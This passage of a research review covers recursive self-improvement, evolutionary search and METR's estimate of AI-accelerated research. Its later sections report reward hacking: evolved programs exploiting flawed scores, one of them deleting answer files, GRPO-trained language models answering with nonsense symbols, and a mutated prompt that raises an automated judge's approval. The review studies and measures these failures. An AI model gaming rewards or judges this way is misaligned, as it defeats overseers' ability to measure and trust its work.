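Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, but only four of the 26 compare an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point with the same budget. The later improver did better in three of the four. The fourth tested STOP, a 2024 program that uses a language model to improve programs, including itself. Its later versions were better improvers when GPT-4 did the rewriting and worse when the weaker GPT-3.5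 did.

The clearest positive result is in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which describes a system with an extra layer that rewrites the improver. Two copies of one system were improved for another round, one by the original improver and one by the rewritten version. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten version added 7.2. Over five rounds the totals were 20.7 and 26.2 points, but Liu and colleagues note that the gain per round declined in both cases and that the budgets exclude the computation used to rewrite the improver. Some of the advantage might disappear if the original improver could use that computation for more attempts.

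*Hyperagents* (2026) applies a related measure to the Darwin Gödel Machine: the gain of the best agent a system produces in 50 rounds. On a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, the gain was about zero, whether the system started from its first agent or from one that had evolved on other tasks. Despite its large gains on programming benchmarks, the system had not acquired a general skill at making better agents, though it may have acquired one that works only for programming. The paper also describes a version that can edit its own improvement procedure, and reports that those edits carry over to new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count this as a swap test, because the experiment moved the agent that does the task along with the improver.

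A weaker form of recursion is possible if the improver stays the same but keeps a record of what it has tried. *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (2026) tested this by comparing runs with and without such a record from the same starting version. After two more rounds, access to earlier attempts and the lessons drawn from them added 2.17 points with a language model of 32 billion weights, but nothing with a model of 8 billion.

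All four strict comparisons concern systems built around language models. The nearest equivalent for evolved weights is a run in which Metz and colleagues tried using their learned optimiser, VeLO, in place of the optimiser that had trained it, but the run diverged. Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce updates, but that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

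### How much selection can pass on

One reason to expect evolution to accumulate gains slowly is that selection passes on very little information. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues used on Atari games kept 20 of 1,000 networks as parents in each generation. Selection can therefore make a trait at most 50 times as common among the parents as it was among the candidates, for example when exactly 20 candidates have the trait and all of them become parents. Each bit of information halves the possibilities, so one generation of selection can supply at most log₂(50), or about 5.6, bits per survivor.

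Over 300 generations, selection can add at most about 1,700 bits, or 210 bytes, of information to a network with four million weights. Such and colleagues stored a network of this size as a list of random seeds that takes up 1,050 bytes, so selection accounts for at most a fifth of the list and chance accounts for the rest.

An evolution strategy can extract more information because it uses all the scores. There are 30! ways to rank 30 networks, so a ranking supplies up to log₂(30!), or about 108 bits, and exact scores can supply somewhat more. If the scores are noisy, much of this information is about the noise.

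Whether so little information is enough depends on what the network can already do. If the model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing 13 parameters stored each of them in 16 bits, the change took 208 bits. Selection at 5.6 bits per generation could in principle supply that in about 37 generations. A network that starts from random weights needs far more information.

#### The effect of recombination

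In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), David MacKay worked out how much recombination could speed up this process. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of each generation's offspring survives. If offspring are mutated copies of one parent, fitness rises by about one good position per generation at most. If they mix the genomes of two parents, it can rise by about √G.

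Suppose G is a million and each position has an even chance of being good. Fitness then has a standard deviation of 500, and the fitter half of the population averages about 400 more good positions than the whole. This gain is within the limit on selection, which is at most one bit for keeping half the candidates. Each position's chance of being good rises only from 50% to 50.04%, and a million shifts of that size amount to about half a bit.

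Without recombination, the population soon consists of near-copies of a few individuals, and further progress depends on new mutations. Recombination puts the good positions from different survivors into new combinations, which restores the spread in fitness that selection acts on in the next generation.

The result depends on each position contributing independently to fitness, and on a population larger than roughly √G, so that chance does not eliminate good variants. Neural networks violate the first condition, as crossover of the XOR networks showed, because a weight is good or bad only in combination with others. Evolution strategies come closer to MacKay's assumptions because they make small perturbations to the same network, so the effects roughly add up, and each update blends all the perturbations.

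#### Eigen's error threshold

Mutation also destroys what selection has built up. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much of it a self-copying molecule can survive. Let each of L positions be copied wrongly with probability u. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to exp(−uL). If the best sequence reproduces s times as fast as its mutants, it persists only if

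s · exp(−uL) > 1, which means uL < ln s

With s = 10, a genome can average at most 2.3 errors per copy. If one position in a thousand is miscopied, the genome can have about 2,300 positions, and a genome ten times as long needs an error rate per position ten times lower. In MacKay's model, recombination raises the limit from around one mutation per genome to around √G.

Eigen's formula treats every mutant as equally inferior, but a population can tolerate more mutations if many of them do no harm. The best long-run rate in Clune and colleagues' simulations was 4.64 mutations per offspring. Under Eigen's formula, an exact sequence could survive that rate only if it reproduced more than a hundred times as fast as its mutants.

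A computer copies weights exactly, so for neural networks the threshold applies only to mutations the program adds on purpose. The total damage to the network's behaviour matters more than the number of altered weights, so mutations have to be smaller when more weights affect the score.

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann suspected a related threshold of complexity, below which machines could build only machines simpler than themselves and above which they could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models, which would have to obtain and use an adequate description of themselves to cross it. Their proposal is an analogy and doesn't estimate where the threshold lies.

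### Functions that are easy to learn and hard to evolve

Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) analyzes which functions evolution can find in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism computes a function of its inputs, and its fitness is how well the outputs agree with an ideal function, averaged over the inputs it meets. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants and tests each on a limited number of inputs. Selection depends only on the average scores. A class of functions is evolvable if some mutation rule reliably gets close to any ideal function in the class, with work that grows polynomially with the number of input variables, n, and the accuracy required. The work can grow like n², for example, but not like 2ⁿ.

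Parity functions are not evolvable when all inputs are equally common. A parity function depends on a fixed subset of its n binary inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of those are 1, so XOR is the parity of two inputs. These functions are easy to learn from individual examples, because each example gives one equation about which inputs matter, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to identify those inputs.

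An average score doesn't reveal those equations. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all input strings, even if the sets of bits they depend on differ by only one bit. A candidate that has found 14 of the 15 relevant bits therefore scores no better than one that has found none. With n = 30 there are about a billion parity functions, and the scores don't indicate which is right until the search reaches it. Using other kinds of candidates doesn't solve the problem, because Valiant proved that any evolvable class can be learned from statistical averages alone, and Michael Kearns had already proved that parity functions can't be.

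Vitaly Feldman showed in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that a class of functions is evolvable in this model if and only if a learner could find its functions by asking how strongly the ideal function correlates with functions the learner chooses. For any fixed distribution of inputs, everything that can be learned from statistical averages can also evolve. Evolution is weaker if one mutation rule has to work for every distribution, and then even the functions that a single threshold unit computes cannot evolve.

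These theorems do little to favor gradient descent over evolution, because a gradient averaged over many examples is also a statistical average, and training by such gradients has much the same difficulty with parities. The model also rewards only agreement with the finished function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, the simulated world of Clune and colleagues' experiments, to evolve programs that compute EQU, the opposite of XOR. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler logical operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when only EQU was. Intermediate rewards can therefore make a hard function reachable, but the researchers chose the rewards in this experiment.

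### Natural evolution as a precedent

Natural selection worked within similar limits and still produced human brains. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what this implies for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky argued that evolution improved organisms for billions of years while its own method, random variation followed by selection, hardly changed. He treated sexual recombination as a rare exception. On this view, evolution's slow pace would be a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve if it redesigned its own design method.

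Hanson replied in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that this account fits the history of growth badly. It implies that the arrival of humans should have been a much bigger change than farming or industry. By his estimates, the three transitions were of similar size, each making growth roughly 60 to 250 times faster. He puts the doubling time at about 34 million years for the size of the largest animal brains, 224,000 years for the human population under hunting, 900 years for the population under farming, and 15 years for the industrial economy.

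Hanson's figures count against the idea that the most basic changes of method always produce the largest jumps, but they don't settle whether evolution got better at evolving. Brain size can grow exponentially under an unchanging process if typical mutations alter it by a few per cent, because a few per cent of a larger brain is a larger amount. The swap test addresses this problem, since the record shows each method only with the organisms of its own time.

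Other evidence shows more directly that evolution's method has improved. Eigen's threshold would have kept genomes short if cells had not evolved enzymes that correct copying errors. Recombination may have been a rare innovation, as Yudkowsky said, but in MacKay's model it lets selection accumulate information about √G times faster, or a thousand times faster for a genome with a million positions.

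Researchers have also observed such changes in evolving bacteria. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived frozen bacteria from the 500th generation of a long experiment, some from lineages that later took over the population and others from lineages that died out. At that stage the eventual winners were less fit than the losers. But when the researchers restarted evolution many times from both, the winners' descendants usually ended up fitter. An early mutation in the losing lineages had apparently reduced the benefit of later ones.

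In *Experimental Evolution of Evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey required bacteria to switch repeatedly between two forms and replaced lineages that failed to switch in time with copies of successful ones. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than normal, which made the switch easy. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, inherited mutation rates had fallen too low. A high rate could evolve in the bacteria because the researchers selected among whole lineages over many generations, so its long-term benefit could outweigh its immediate harm.

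Evolution's method has therefore changed more than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But the new mutation hot spot helped with only one switch, and the fitter descendants in Woods and colleagues' experiment had retained more ways to improve rather than acquired a better way of generating mutations. Neither experiment shows that one improvement in evolvability makes the next come sooner.

#### The bias in having evolved

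The success of evolution on Earth may also have been a fluke, a problem that *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. That would be true whether it evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, so our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and how weak depends on which of two disputed assumptions one accepts. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. In a large enough universe, some observers exist whether or not intelligence evolves easily, so our existence favours neither view. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which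 supports the view that intelligence evolves easily.

Evidence from octopuses and crows is less exposed to this bias, because human observers could have existed without either of them. Both can solve complicated problems, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had at most a very simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck. The cases don't show whether such luck was needed for the steps before the common ancestor, such as the origin of life, or for the last step to human intelligence.

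#### The cost of running evolution again

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on computers, as part of a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied about 10²¹ animals alive at a time, most of them as small as worms, by about 10⁴ operations per second in each nervous system and about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. The product is 10⁴¹ operations, at least a hundred trillion times more than the largest known AI training runs of 2025, which used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Cotra gave this method only a tenth of the weight in her forecast and used it mainly as a cautious upper estimate.

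Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that the estimate of evolution's computation may not be an upper estimate, because it counts what nervous systems computed but almost nothing for their environment. Simulating bodies, predators and weather in enough detail could take far more computation. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a single rerun of evolution might also fail to produce intelligence if Earth was lucky.

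Other considerations make the estimate too high. Natural selection acted on reproductive success, whereas engineers could test for intelligence directly. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes the more basic objection that the amount of computation evolution used is almost no guide to how much a different method needs. Gradient descent has since supported that objection by producing highly capable models with a minute fraction of 10⁴¹ operations. The estimate is still relevant to evolution from scratch, and it suggests that copying nature's procedure on nature's scale is impractical.

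### Where measured acceleration comes from

AI development has sped up because models do research work, not because weights are evolved. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

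*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the main measure, a combined benchmark score, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

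Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to tenfold. She argues that if better models keep speeding up the work that produces their successors, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

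Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Faster researchers can make use of more experiments, so a company has good reason to buy more computing power for research at the same time. With a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

and an allowance for that extra computing power, AI's share falls below half. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since on Tadepalli's account the company buys the extra computing power because AI has made its researchers faster.

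METR's estimate covers a single course of development at one company, during which the models, research methods and computing power all changed together. It is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is not a swap test, which would give last year's models and this year's the same starting model, staff and computing power, and compare the successors they produce.

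## Fitness tests that reward the wrong behaviour

Every gain in these comparisons was a gain in some score, and selection responds only to the score. If two networks score the same, the one that does what its designer wanted has no advantage over the other. The designer can steer evolution only by choosing what to test and how to score it.

### Scores and examples

Training on labelled examples gives more control than a fitness score. Suppose a network that should recognise handwritten digits mistakes a 7 for a 1. The label supplies the right answer, so training can raise the output for 7 and lower the output for 1. A total score, such as 940 of 1,000 images right, doesn't identify the 60 mistakes or the answers the network should have given.

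These two kinds of feedback don't correspond exactly to evolution and gradient descent. An evolutionary program can compute fitness from a table of right answers, as in the XOR example, and reinforcement learning uses gradients to learn from scores. But people often use evolution because nobody can write down the right outputs. Nobody knows the correct force for every joint of a walking robot at every instant, so the designer scores the distance travelled, and any way of covering that distance earns the same score.

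### Four tests that went wrong

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that surprised the people running them, and many of these are cases of reward hacking. Four of them are:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
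|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature that jumps | Greatest height reached by the block that started lowest | A long pole with large blocks on top, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| A neural network that learns during its lifetime which objects are edible | Rewards for eating food and punishments for eating poison | A network that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating |
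| Software that brings a landing aircraft to a quick, safe stop | Low mechanical stress in a simulation | A braking force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero |

The jumping test was Peter Krcah's second attempt. He had first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. The new score ruled out the towers but rewarded the toppling poles, whose "jumps" scored almost ten times higher than before. Judged by the scores alone, this looked like a great success, and Krcah found the trick only by watching the creatures move.

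The sorting test checked the order of the output but not whether the numbers were still there. In another experiment with GenProg, the system that evolved the empty list, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. The test then gave every program a perfect score, so selection had no differences to act on.

In the food experiment, the rewards were correct, but the order of the objects was flawed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by doing the opposite of what its last reward suggested. The networks that did this had almost no connections. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. Gradient descent could have found the same pattern, since it was in the data.

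The aircraft score would have worked in a correct simulation. But the simulator stored the force as a number of limited size, so a large enough force rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. But they think a mismatch between the intended goal and the scored one is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. In the program-repair experiments, closing the loopholes eventually produced working programs. This remedy requires someone to notice each loophole, which is much easier with a toppling pole than with a language model whose answers only look right.

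### When the path to the goal lowers the score

A fitness score can be highest for the wanted behaviour and still lead the search away from it, if the steps towards that behaviour score lower than the current behaviour. Researchers call such a measure deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied the problem with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolved the network that steered it. Each network's fitness was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the run.

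In the harder of two mazes, dead ends came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end 20 units from the goal, and a mutant follows the start of the real route and stops 100 units away. The mutant's fitness is 80 points lower, so selection will probably remove it before its descendants can get further along the route.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with novelty search, which ignores the distance to the goal and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a final position x is its average distance from the k nearest positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

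ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest of those positions. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there earns little, however close it is to the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to end the search.

Each method ran 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The control selected parents at random.

| Basis of selection | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
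|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Later experiments had similar results. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding closeness failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what past trends predict, succeeded in 67.

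Closeness to the goal fails as a fitness measure partly because two robots can be equally close to it in different parts of the maze. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search worked better with a rough record of the robot's position than with its exact fitness. When the search rewarded unusual distances from the goal instead of unusual positions, it solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. When it used position but recorded only which of 16 large squares the robot was in, it still solved the maze, though it took about three times as many evaluations.

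Dropping the objective has drawbacks. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places outside it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. Someone also has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Final position is an obvious choice when the goal is a place, but there is no equally obvious choice for a language model. The designer also loses control over the direction of the search, since novelty search rewards a new kind of failure or harm as much as progress. It suits problems where a program can detect a solution once the search has found one.

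### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues list lower susceptibility to reward hacking among the general advantages of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights, to give shorter answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

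with lengths in characters. There were only two training questions. One was 3 + 5, with the target answer "8". The other was whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the target "No".

The reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so a model can get a perfect score with short nonsense. On the first question, "8", "7" and "#" all score the maximum of 0. On the second, "No" scores 0, while "Yes", which follows from the premises, scores −1.

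Both methods generated 30 answers per question in each of 1,000 iterations, and Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times. GRPO can include a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. Drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Qiu and colleagues measured reward and drift on eight new questions, such as one about the capital of France. The table gives averages and the spread between runs, with rewards rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters.

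| Method | Reward | Drift | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

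With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes learned to answer with a few meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy did not do this, even though it had no penalty. With σ = 0.0015, it earned the highest reward in the table, with about half the drift of the best GRPO setting. Its results also varied much less between runs.

These results support the claim, but the evidence is limited. The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO models that did not. This probably explains why drift appears lowest in GRPO without a penalty, even though a penalty should reduce drift. Qiu and colleagues also did only 12 evolutionary runs, across three values of σ. If each run had a one-in-five chance of hacking the reward, all 12 would still avoid it about 7% of the time.

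Neither method reached the maximum reward on the new questions. A reward of 0.919 means answers still differed from the target length by about 160 characters on average. More training might have led the evolution strategy to the same loophole. Low drift on eight short questions is also weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution can damage them.

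### Whether averaging protects against exploits

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an evolution strategy improves the average reward of a distribution of weights around the central network. If an exploit depended on precise weights, nearby networks would score poorly and the average would be low, so the search would not favour it.

Averaging scores over perturbations discourages exploits only if they are fragile. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.9 under every perturbation, while an exploit scores 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. The exploit's average score is its chance of surviving, so the evolution strategy favours it whenever that chance is above 90%. Exploits are often simple, which may make them sturdy enough for averaging to favour them. For example, a network that ignores what it is offered and alternates between eating and not eating has less for a mutation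 to break than one that learns which objects are food.

In the comments on the forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, one side argued that evolution strategies settle in wider regions of good weights. The other side replied that both methods estimate the slope of the reward, and that even if a large σ does favour wide regions, there is no general reason for reward hacks to be more brittle than honest solutions. One commenter suggested measuring how the reward changes as the weights move away from a hacked solution. An easy way to test this would be to add noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO models that answered with nonsense and see whether they still did so.

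The second explanation is that the two methods find exploits differently. GRPO picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so it occasionally produces a nonsense symbol, and the reward then makes that symbol more likely. In 1,000 iterations it generates 60,000 answers to the two training questions. If the original model answered with nonsense one time in a thousand, GRPO would produce about 60 such answers even if training never made them more common. The evolution strategy takes only the most likely answer from each perturbed model, so it produces nonsense only if a perturbation makes nonsense the most likely answer.

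That could well reduce hacking on this task. But on Countdown, perturbing the weights brought out an ability that the smallest model had almost never shown, and it should help find rare exploits in the same way.

### Evidence from 2026

There still seems to be no direct comparison of evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on tasks with a known loophole. Comparisons from 2026 have measured other things. Hoy and colleagues switched off GRPO's drift penalty, which is the right way to match the two methods, but they studied accuracy and drift through weight space. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines the range of problems that models trained with each method can solve. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search for loopholes that uses the same reward, but the search evolves written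 strategies rather than weights.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive because it covers one model family. The comparison doesn't include a version trained by evolution, so it can't show whether evolution would have led to less hacking.

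Searches that never change the weights also find exploits. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) applied GEPA, an evolutionary method that rewrites a model's instructions, to tasks with flawed rewards. The resulting instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour while keeping its legitimate gains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a mutated prompt that raised an automated judge's approval of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects had not changed.

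Wahi also shows why low drift doesn't prove that a model isn't hacking. If the original model answers a question with one meaningless symbol 10% of the time, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence from the original of ln 10, or about 2.3, over whole answers. A model that always gives a correct answer that the original chose once in a thousand times has a divergence of about 6.9, three times as large.

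### What a fair test would have to match

Both methods should start from the same model, on a task with a loophole that the model almost never uses before training. *Steering RL Training* describes such a set-up with a small model, in which hacking appears only through training. The real task also needs an independent test, because faults in the reward can't be detected from the reward itself.

The methods should be compared at equal reward as well as at equal numbers of answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the score and real quality grows as optimisation gets stronger, so a method that improves the score more slowly will look safer. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO models trained at low learning rates stayed close to the original model and earned little extra reward.

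Drift penalties should be available to both methods or to neither, since a program can subtract a penalty from fitness as easily as from any other reward. A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty kept the model's mix of answers close to the original's, which was worse than the mix training would have reached.

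*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. The results should include the runs that hack. Two further variations would test the explanations. If averaging over weights protects against exploits, hacking should become rarer as σ increases, at the same level of reward. If the protection comes from using only the most likely answers, it should disappear when words are randomly sampled from the perturbed models' outputs.

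### Which problems are particular to evolution

Flawed scores are a problem for any optimiser. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the failures in language models to the use of imperfect measures with capable models, whatever the details of training. Deceptive scores affect any method that moves by small improvements, so gradient descent on the robot's distance from the goal could get stuck in the same dead ends. Evolution and reinforcement learning both have the difficulty of lacking correct outputs to learn from.

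Random mutation may take longer to find an exploit than a coding agent that can read code, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a large population can try many mutations, and one that makes a program delete the answer files can work without any understanding of why.

Evolution strategies also favour weights that tolerate disturbance, which the designer may not have asked for. Evolution also assigns credit more coarsely than GRPO does. Suppose each correct answer earns one point and each harmful answer loses one, and a mutation makes a model give three more correct answers and two more harmful ones. The total rises by one, so selection favours the mutation as a whole. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it can make the harmful answers less likely while reinforcing the correct ones. An evolutionary program selects on the total alone, so the designer must anticipate the harm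 and set a penalty large enough that no ordinary gain can outweigh it.

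## Changes in abilities the fitness test does not measure

A designer can penalise a harm only if the fitness test detects it. If a change doesn't affect the score, selection neither favours nor removes it. An evolution strategy makes many such changes, because every update alters all the weights, including those that don't matter for the task.

### A random walk in the flat directions

Take a weight that has no effect on the score. In each step, the program changes it by

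(α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where Zᵢ is the normalised score of network i and εᵢ is its random number for this weight. Normalisation makes the squares of the Zᵢ add up to N. Because the weight doesn't affect the score, the Zᵢ are unrelated to the εᵢ, and the sum is pure noise with variance N. The change therefore averages zero and has variance α²/N. Over d such weights, the squared length of a step is about α²d/N. The steps point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up. After T steps,

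squared distance from the start ≈ α²dT/N

With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used on their four-billion-weight model, each step should add about 75 to the squared distance. This accounts for the distances they measured, which were 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. In a separate 500-step run on one task, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly, 3.6% more slowly than the formula predicts. For a Llama model with three billion weights, it grew 2.4% faster than predicted. With GRPO, the distance levelled off within about 50 steps.

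The formula accurately predicts how far the model moved without using any information about the task, so the task had almost no influence on that distance. The main exceptions were the tiny share of weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers.

After 100 steps, a typical weight had moved by about 0.0014, slightly less than the perturbation scale σ of 0.0015. Since α was half of σ, the accumulated drift reaches the size of a single test perturbation after 4N, or 120, steps. Each fitness test measures how well the model does the target task after a random displacement of that size, but not whether it can still do other tasks.

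### What the drift did to other abilities

Hoy and colleagues trained the model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a text, in that order, with 100 evolutionary steps on each. After each task, they tested other abilities with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a length limit.

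| Last task trained | Evolution: distance | Evolution: MMLU | Evolution: IFEval | GRPO: distance | GRPO: MMLU | GRPO: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.5% | 79.7% | 0 | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| Countdown | 87.28 | 77.0% | 80.0% | 1.00 | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| Mathematics | 122.76 | 76.2% | 82.6% | 1.15 | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 1.65 | 78.0% | 81.7% |
| Reading | 173.00 | 73.8% | 81.9% | 1.84 | 78.3% | 78.4% |

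On MMLU, the evolved model got worse at every stage, while the GRPO model ended slightly better than it began. The evolved model's loss of 3.7 points amounts to about 520 of the 14,042 questions. IFEval shows the opposite pattern, but the evidence is weaker because the test has only 541 prompts. The evolved model's gain amounts to 12 prompts and the GRPO model's loss to seven, and chance could explain either.

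The damage seems to come from how far evolution moved the weights. Moving them in a random direction lowered the scores on these two tests in much the same way as moving them in evolution's direction. GRPO's direction did more harm per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the weights only about a hundredth as far.

Mixing the weights of the two solutions showed no loss barrier between them, so most of the line between them runs in directions where moving barely changes performance on the four training tasks. The drop in MMLU score suggests that moving in some of these directions reduces general knowledge.

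Training on one task also changed the model's answers on the other three. The average change on the other tasks, measured by KL divergence, was 53% of the change on the trained task under evolution and 23% under GRPO. The spread across the three runs was 41 percentage points for evolution and 11 for GRPO, so three runs are too few to establish a difference. Training on mathematics changed the evolved models' chemistry answers by 0.27 to 1.28, and the GRPO models' by at most 0.02. But the largest single change came from a GRPO run in which training on chemistry shifted the reading answers by 4.4, compared with 0.04 in the median run.

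The evolved models also lost some of what they had just learned. Their average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% straight after training to 64.9% after the other three tasks, with a spread of almost nine points between runs. GRPO's accuracy stayed at about 70%. In a single run on the Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with evolution and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

### How general the forgetting is

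A network forgets when it loses earlier abilities while training on a new task. The strongest claim that evolution causes forgetting comes from *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which compares evolution with GRPO on four tasks and two models, with 200 training examples per task. The table gives the best accuracy on the task being trained.

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B: evolution | Qwen2.5-1.5B: GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B: evolution | Llama-3.2-1B: GRPO |
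|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH | 59.1% | 63.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

The methods were within about four points of each other in seven of the eight comparisons, and GRPO won the other by 22 points.

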